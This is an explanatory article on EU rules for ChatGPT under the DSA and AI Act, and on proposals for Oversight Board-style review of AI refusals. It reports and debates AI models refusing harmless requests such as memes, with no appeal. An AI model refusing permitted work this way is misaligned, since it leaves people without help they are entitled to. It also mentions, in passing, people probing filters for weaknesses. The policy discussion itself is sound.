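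On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks from the service, including risks to elections, minors and fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that OpenAI will also have to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

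It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Commission based the designation on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many chats involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to include in its risk assessment, but the Commission hasn't settled this. The duties may therefore not apply when someone uploads a meme to ChatGPT or asks it to draw one.

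A separate EU law, the AI Act, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models (including by simulating attacks), reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the authorities. It doesn't require them to publish how often their filters block harmless requests, or to offer an appeal when a model refuses one. People can complain to an authority if they believe a company has broken the Act, but wrongly refusing a meme usually wouldn't break it.

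For dangerous instructions, testing before release is more useful than an appeal, because no later decision can make someone forget what they have read. Testing helps much less when the filter keeps rejecting a person's harmless picture.

### Is the platforms' system worth copying?

Several members of Meta's Oversight Board want AI companies to accept similar outside review. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) call for a body with secure funding, control over its membership, standards the company can't change at will, and published, binding decisions. Their Board has issued more than 200 decisions and over 300 recommendations, and by its count Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. They concede that content moderation differs from AI governance, but argue that both require restraining private companies with great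 power over the public.

In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel, another Board member, applies the argument to Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude, which describes the values the company wants the model to have. She objects that it gives users no right to appeal and provides for no outside review. If Claude refuses to answer a political question, she wants it to explain why and say whether it could have restricted the user less.

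The Oversight Board has relevant experience, but it also has an interest in the answer. It has openly sought work beyond Meta, which still funds it, but Engadget reports that no other company has publicly shown interest.

Critics doubt that the Board has restrained even Meta. After Meta changed its moderation policies in January 2025 without the Board's input, a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others urged the Board's members to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, argues that current politics rewards oversight that follows formal procedures but is disconnected from any real goal. The 75% figure doesn't answer this criticism, because it counts adopted recommendations and doesn't measure whether Meta's filters made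 fewer mistakes afterwards.

Individual decisions would also be harder to review for AI models than for platforms. A reviewer can look again at a post that a platform removed, but a model may answer the same request differently each time, so the reviewer would have to repeat the request many times and look for a pattern. Detailed explanations of refusals would help people who are testing the filter for weaknesses, so a provider could reasonably explain a refusal about a meme in full and give fewer details when the subject is a weapon.

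An article in Just Security proposes spreading the work among oversight boards, watchdog groups, academic labs and user councils. These groups can count refusals without a company's permission, as the Oversight Board did. But they would need the company's records to learn how many account bans were wrong, or how many harmful requests succeeded in private chats.
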